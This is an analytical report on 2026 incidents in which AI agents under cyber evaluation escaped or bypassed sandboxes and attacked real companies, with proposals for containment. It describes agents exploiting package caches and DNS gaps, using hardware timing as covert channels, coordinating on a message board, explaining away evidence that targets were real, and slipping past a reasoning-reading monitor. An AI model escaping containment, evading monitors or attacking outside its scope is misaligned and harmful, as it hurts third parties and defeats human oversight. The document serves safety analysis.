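| Connected by mistake | Irregular's tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models | An open connection, direct or through machines in the exercise | Reviews of old records, starting with Anthropic's |
| Connected on purpose | AISI's test | Access that AISI had allowed | An alert about Tor traffic |
| Isolation broken by the agents | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July | A zero-day in the package cache | An alert about an attack on OpenAI's own cloud systems |

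Press reports have often failed to distinguish between these groups. A CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco attributes Meta's breach to an inadvertent error, "similar to previously disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic". The comparison is correct for the OpenAI case that Irregular found, but not for the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI incident most readers would have had in mind.

Other reports made the opposite error. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta's model reached the internet "on its own", although Irregular had stated that Meta's case involved no sandbox escape. The headline of *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) describes an escape, but the article's summary attributes this to a misconfiguration.

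Misconfiguration therefore doesn't explain every incident. Correct settings would have kept Irregular's agents offline, but OpenAI's cache worked as intended until the agents attacked it with a zero-day, even if the design around it was weak. AISI's network was also configured as intended, although its prompt contained errors.

Even for Irregular's tests, "misconfiguration" may not fully describe what went wrong. Anthropic's July report also mentions a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. The connection may therefore have been normal for some of these tests, and the mistake may have been telling the models they had no internet access. Irregular's statement that the access was unintentional is evidence against this.

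An open connection explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model act as its developer intends. It withdrew that judgement in September. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and for pursuing the task recklessly.

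Anthropic attributes part of the trouble with Mythos 5 to a training decision. It trained one version of the model on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake.

Google still says its case was not misalignment. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the company says Gemini believed the sites were part of the authorised test and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. That may be right, but Anthropic said much the same about its own models in July, based on what they had written in their reasoning, and changed its mind after closer study. Google has published nothing comparable that would let outsiders check its account.

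### What the agents knew

Most of the evidence about what these agents believed comes from Anthropic's September assessment. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days outside researchers spent at OpenAI.

| Agent | How it described the systems it attacked | What stopped it, in the run or in later replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI incident | Parts of a simulated internet | In replays, an unambiguous statement that the host was real |
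| Anthropic's research model | Other contestants' targets in a sealed replica of the internet | Recognising a real company, though it seldom stopped in replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | In replays, a clear statement that access was prohibited |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Its budget ran out |
| Gemini, according to Google | Part of the authorised test | Realising that the companies were real |
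| Agents in AISI's test | Unclear; AISI calls the evidence mixed | AISI ended the runs |
| OpenAI's agents in July | Real and outside the task | For most, the end of the run or Hugging Face's response |

An agent that sincerely mistakes the internet for a simulation should stop when told the truth. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the malicious package raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet ended the original plan, and in 22 per cent of those replays the model then looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

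Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to be evidence of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly reached that judgement in about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, and the copies saw the evidence without that context. This false statement gave the agent a fair reason to suspect a simulation, but did little to justify its continuing to suspect one for more than a thousand actions without ever running a proper check.

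Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real when Anthropic paused the transcript and asked. In 75 per cent, it said it had permission to access the system, but when asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. In replays, further proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a banner forbidding access reduced how often it acted against the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading.

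In July, one of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism was that the research model had stopped on its own. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. But when given an approved command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also sought a way to abandon its task, but did not have an approved one.

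OpenAI's July agents present a harder problem because they already had the information that would have corrected the agents in the other tests. They knew that Hugging Face was real and that attacking it was outside their instructions, yet most of those that joined the attack continued. Better labelling of the test would not have given them new information on either point. With such agents, testers have to rely on the models' training and on barriers that work whatever the agent thinks.

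Stating the rules more firmly might help with both kinds of agent, but the effect can fade. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to include a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. OpenAI's product prompt might weaken in the same way, since it comes at the start of a run lasting days and the model takes many turns after reading it.

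An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation is in one respect harder to catch. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 transcript with a monitor that reads both an agent's reasoning and its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The reasoning of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, would have made them easier to detect.

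Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where earlier agents had left instructions. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding such shortcuts in training contributed to the July attack. The simulation is weaker evidence that the production models are safe, because Mythos 5 made no attacks in it either, despite having already broken into a real company's database.

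## Isolating tests of offensive capability

In a test of hacking ability, the tester switches off the filters that would normally block an attack, rewards the agent for exploiting flaws, and gives it working tools and plenty of time. The sandbox is also software with flaws, so the agent can use the skills being tested to escape. A better model therefore needs a stronger sandbox, but the tester doesn't know how good the model is until the test is over.

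Every way of strengthening the sandbox has a drawback, usually that tests become less realistic or slower. In July, OpenAI said its emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It published lasting changes in August and tightened them in October, after another escape.

### No outbound path, or a filtered one

The simplest design gives the sandbox no direct or indirect route to any outside machine. An agent that exploits an internal server can attack only other systems inside the sandbox. This design also protects real companies that an agent mistakes for part of the exercise, as agents did in Irregular's tests.

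Isolation limits some tests more than others. ExploitGym supplies the source code, the compiled program and the target, so an agent needs little from outside except software packages. Isolation has a greater effect on tests like AISI's, which imitate a human attacker's working conditions. Without the web and its tools, a model may score below what a criminal using it could achieve. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

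Filtered network access keeps a test more realistic than full isolation, but anything on the approved list becomes part of the containment boundary. In July, OpenAI's outbound block held, but the agents got out indirectly through the package cache. Under its August plan, OpenAI bars high-risk jobs from direct and indirect internet access but lets them use a cached web service where a workflow needs it. Other research jobs can also fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

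Less than a month after OpenAI published the plan, a model escaped again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the network address for a name. Administrators easily overlook DNS as a way out because computers need it for so many ordinary purposes. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI's upgrades since the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

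OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. The copy goes out of date and may still contain answers to a benchmark, but an agent can't use it to attack anyone. OpenAI concedes that complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

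The evidence favours running a benchmark like ExploitGym with no outbound path, because in both escapes, eleven weeks apart, the models got out through an ordinary supporting service.

### Packages and other shared services

If the sandbox has no outbound path, the tester has to supply packages some other way. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary".

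The sandboxes didn't need a server with live internet access, but loading every package beforehand is hard because nobody can predict everything an agent will need during a run that lasts days. A missing component could end a promising attempt and make the model look weaker than it is. It could also accidentally make a task impossible, as a missing file did in May. A reasonable compromise would be to preload the packages that agents requested most in earlier runs and have staff add others in batches from a machine that no sandbox can reach.

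A preloaded store is still a risk if many runs can write to the same one, because agents could build another message board there. Giving each run its own store prevents this, and an agent that takes over its store gains nothing belonging to other runs. Running tens of thousands of separate package servers would be expensive, but each sandbox could instead have its store on an attached read-only disk, which would leave far less software for an agent to attack.

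Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reconfigured its research environments to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force even when nobody needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), government guidance for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

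Separate services may still run on the same hardware. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environments, and Kitson reports that some of them communicated between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. This channel is probably too slow for the files that agents traded in July, and it works only if another agent is looking for the signal. OpenAI has added systems to detect covert channels. Running each test on its own physical computer would remove the timing channel, but few testers could afford that at OpenAI's scale.

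### Virtual machines and separate network controls

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run inside virtual machines. These generally take longer to start and use more memory than containers, which adds up over tens of thousands of runs. The two agents that took over their virtual machines in July did not reach the systems beneath them, which is some evidence that virtual machines are useful for isolation.

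Stronger virtual machines would not have prevented the July escape, because the agents could use the cache from inside an intact sandbox. Models can also break out of virtual machines. In OpenAI's stress tests, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, some models escaped from small virtual machines by exploiting a series of bugs. OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel and other open-source projects, including gVisor and Kata Containers, which many organisations use for isolation.

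Testers can also measure an agent's ability to escape a sandbox before relying on one. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark AISI introduced in March to test whether agents can break out of containers.

OpenAI's plan also puts network controls at the sandbox and in the cluster around it, so an agent should need to defeat both. This adds a second set of rules to maintain, and some legitimate work will fail when the two sets conflict.

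The second layer's usefulness depends on what it checks. If both layers had allowed connections to the package cache, the agents' requests in July would have passed through both, because each request would have been from a sandbox to an approved server. Stopping those requests required a control on the cache's own connections. OpenAI's plan appears to cover this, since it limits paths through shared services and aims to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. The second measure also addresses the gateways that agents created on 19 July.

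The two layers must also use separate administrator credentials. If one of the secrets that agents read that day had given access to both layers, the second would have added no protection.

### Clearing up between runs

If each evaluation had started in a clean environment, the later model would not have had the stolen signing key it used. Cleaning takes time, and testers should copy the storage first because wiping it can destroy evidence. OpenAI's August plan has no separate item for clearing stored data between runs, although removing shared services leaves less to clear.

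Cleaning cannot remove some leftovers, such as the GitHub accounts that AISI's agents reused or habits that a model keeps from its training. OpenAI's research model had trained while the earlier message board was available, and its agents built a new one less than three days after the rebuilt cache came online. This doesn't prove that the model had learned to build message boards in training, but wiping the server didn't prevent its agents from building another.

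### Screening out impossible tasks

At least a fifth of ExploitGym's tasks may have no legitimate solution, and agents given such tasks had more reason to look for answers elsewhere. Removing those tasks would weaken a major cause of the July attack and make the score more meaningful.

A tester can seldom prove that a flaw is unexploitable, and usually knows only that nobody has exploited it yet. If OpenAI had removed the 198 tasks that no model had solved, it would have lost the ones most likely to reveal a sudden advance. It could instead run them separately, with closer monitoring and a lower limit on the agent's computing, although AISI has found that raising this limit changes the capability a test measures.

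Tasks can also be impossible by accident. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations, combined with the scale of its training, make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. These checks are easier to do on the simulated networks AISI builds itself than on a benchmark made from hundreds of real flaws.

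Letting agents give up takes fewer resources, and an approved command for doing so worked well in Anthropic's replays. Some models would probably use the command too early and lower their scores, but the tester could see how often this happened and rerun those tasks.

### Stopping every run at once

Since its slow response on 19 July, OpenAI has been developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

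OpenAI monitors agents' written reasoning and actions. Under its new alert rule, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reverses the presumption that the on-call staff applied on 27 June. The drawback is lost work, because agents in a hacking test do suspicious things all day and a pause could interrupt thousands of legitimate runs. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate. If most alerts are harmless, tired staff may start to dismiss them too quickly.

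| Alert | Tester | Time until the runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| 19 July | OpenAI | More than five and a half hours before staff began stopping runs |
| 28 July | AISI | Within an hour |
| 20 September | OpenAI | About two and a half hours |

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the last case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours before it ended.

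The Australian guidance usefully calls for testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A laboratory could do this by regularly halting real evaluations without warning. It would lose some computing time but learn whether the shutdown mechanism can stop every run.

### Whether current monitoring would have caught the July attack

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first theft of server data, the alert would have come by early on 10 July, before agents found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. A prompt halt would probably have prevented the breach.

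However, the claim covers only the alert. The 30-minute rule makes staff less likely to let agents continue, as they did on 27 June, but it can't fix a broken shutdown system.

Replaying a known attack is also an easy test for a monitor. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in July on a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated every case they missed as low severity. In one of those missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared, then explored and logged in to its user's other machines and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees. That may have been harmless, but the July attack also arose from agents searching for things they lacked.

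The September alert is better evidence for OpenAI's claim, because the monitoring had to catch an escape that nobody had yet studied. But the alert was a single case in a training environment, and a hacking test contains much more harmless activity that looks like an attack.

METR reported in October 2026 that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

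Wider monitoring will help only while monitors can understand what they see. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but a later model might give a monitor much less to read.

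### What a sandbox must now withstand

The newest models are much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both models' results on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

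AISI's December result shows a larger change. Its Zero Energy range, a simulated company network, has stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

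Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took longer than that to begin stopping the agents.

The result is not a reliable forecast of attacks on real companies. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models a head start. Because of the error, the 12 successes do not show how often the models would have broken in from the intended starting point. If Sol's runs had the same error, that error can't explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded.

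These caveats are less reassuring for someone designing a sandbox, because similar conditions occur in tests of hacking ability. Laboratories switch off the same safeguards for these tests. In July, OpenAI's agents also worked for days without effective opposition inside the company, and they started with access to a server they could exploit. Set-up errors, such as Irregular's open connections and the September DNS gap, are common in test environments too. A designer should therefore assume that a current model can defeat a well-secured network when nobody is responding, including through routes the designer does not know about.

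The Zero Energy result concerns ability, since the models had been told to attack the network. It provides no evidence of how often they would attack the sandbox itself without being told to.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". If AISI's specialists misjudged this, other testers should allow a wide margin when they predict what the next model can break.

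### Containment, conduct or delay

One response to the July failure is that better containment is enough. Barriers work regardless of what an agent believes or wants, so they can protect outsiders even from a model whose training has gone wrong. A laboratory can also attack its own sandbox first and fix the flaws it finds, as OpenAI did in October.

The weakness of this position is that a laboratory can attack its sandbox only with the models it already has, and the next model to be tested may be stronger than any of them. Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, so a laboratory that had tested a network with Sol might have thought it safe just before a model arrived that could defeat it. OpenAI acknowledges, in Kitson's summary, that more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. One thorough inspection is not enough because,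 as OpenAI also points out in its August report, systems change constantly and small human errors can reopen closed gaps.

Others put more weight on the models' behaviour, because no sandbox is certain to hold. OpenAI plans to train models more on operational boundaries, use rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour, and train agents to resist messages from unverified channels. It will also set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned before the Hugging Face attack that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

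Better conduct would reduce the number of agents that try to escape, and July's message board shows why that number matters. But nobody can yet rely on good conduct. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which spread through software other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

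OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A laboratory needs to test some of them before that training is complete, when it has the least reason to trust their behavior.

The most cautious position is that some tests should wait until a laboratory has proved that its test environment is isolated. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI for something close to this in August. No laboratory could meet this condition literally, because testers can't prove that such a complex environment has no unknown flaws. If the tests were delayed indefinitely, the laboratory also wouldn't know what a model could do while its own staff kept using it.

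Delaying only the tests would miss part of the danger, because the September escape happened in training, as did the first package-cache misuse that OpenAI has explained. If an environment isn't safe enough to test a model's hacking ability, OpenAI should also hesitate to train that model there with similar tools. In August, it held back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules.

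The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a delay can work if it ends when stated conditions are met. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessing how it designs tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI made these changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most evaluations about two months after the incident. A delay of that length is acceptable for most tests, though it could be a long time for a laboratory about to release a model.

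This conditional delay seems the best of the three positions, provided the conditions cover both containment and conduct. Before the most dangerous tests, I would require at least a test of the shutdown system and an attack on the sandbox by the strongest available model. Neither would guarantee isolation, but a laboratory that can't pass them has no good reason to start tens of thousands of runs.

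At present each laboratory decides for itself whether it is ready. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements, although its work could later inform formal standards. An international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders can measure a laboratory against such guidance, but a company under pressure to release a model can still decide that its sandbox is good enough.
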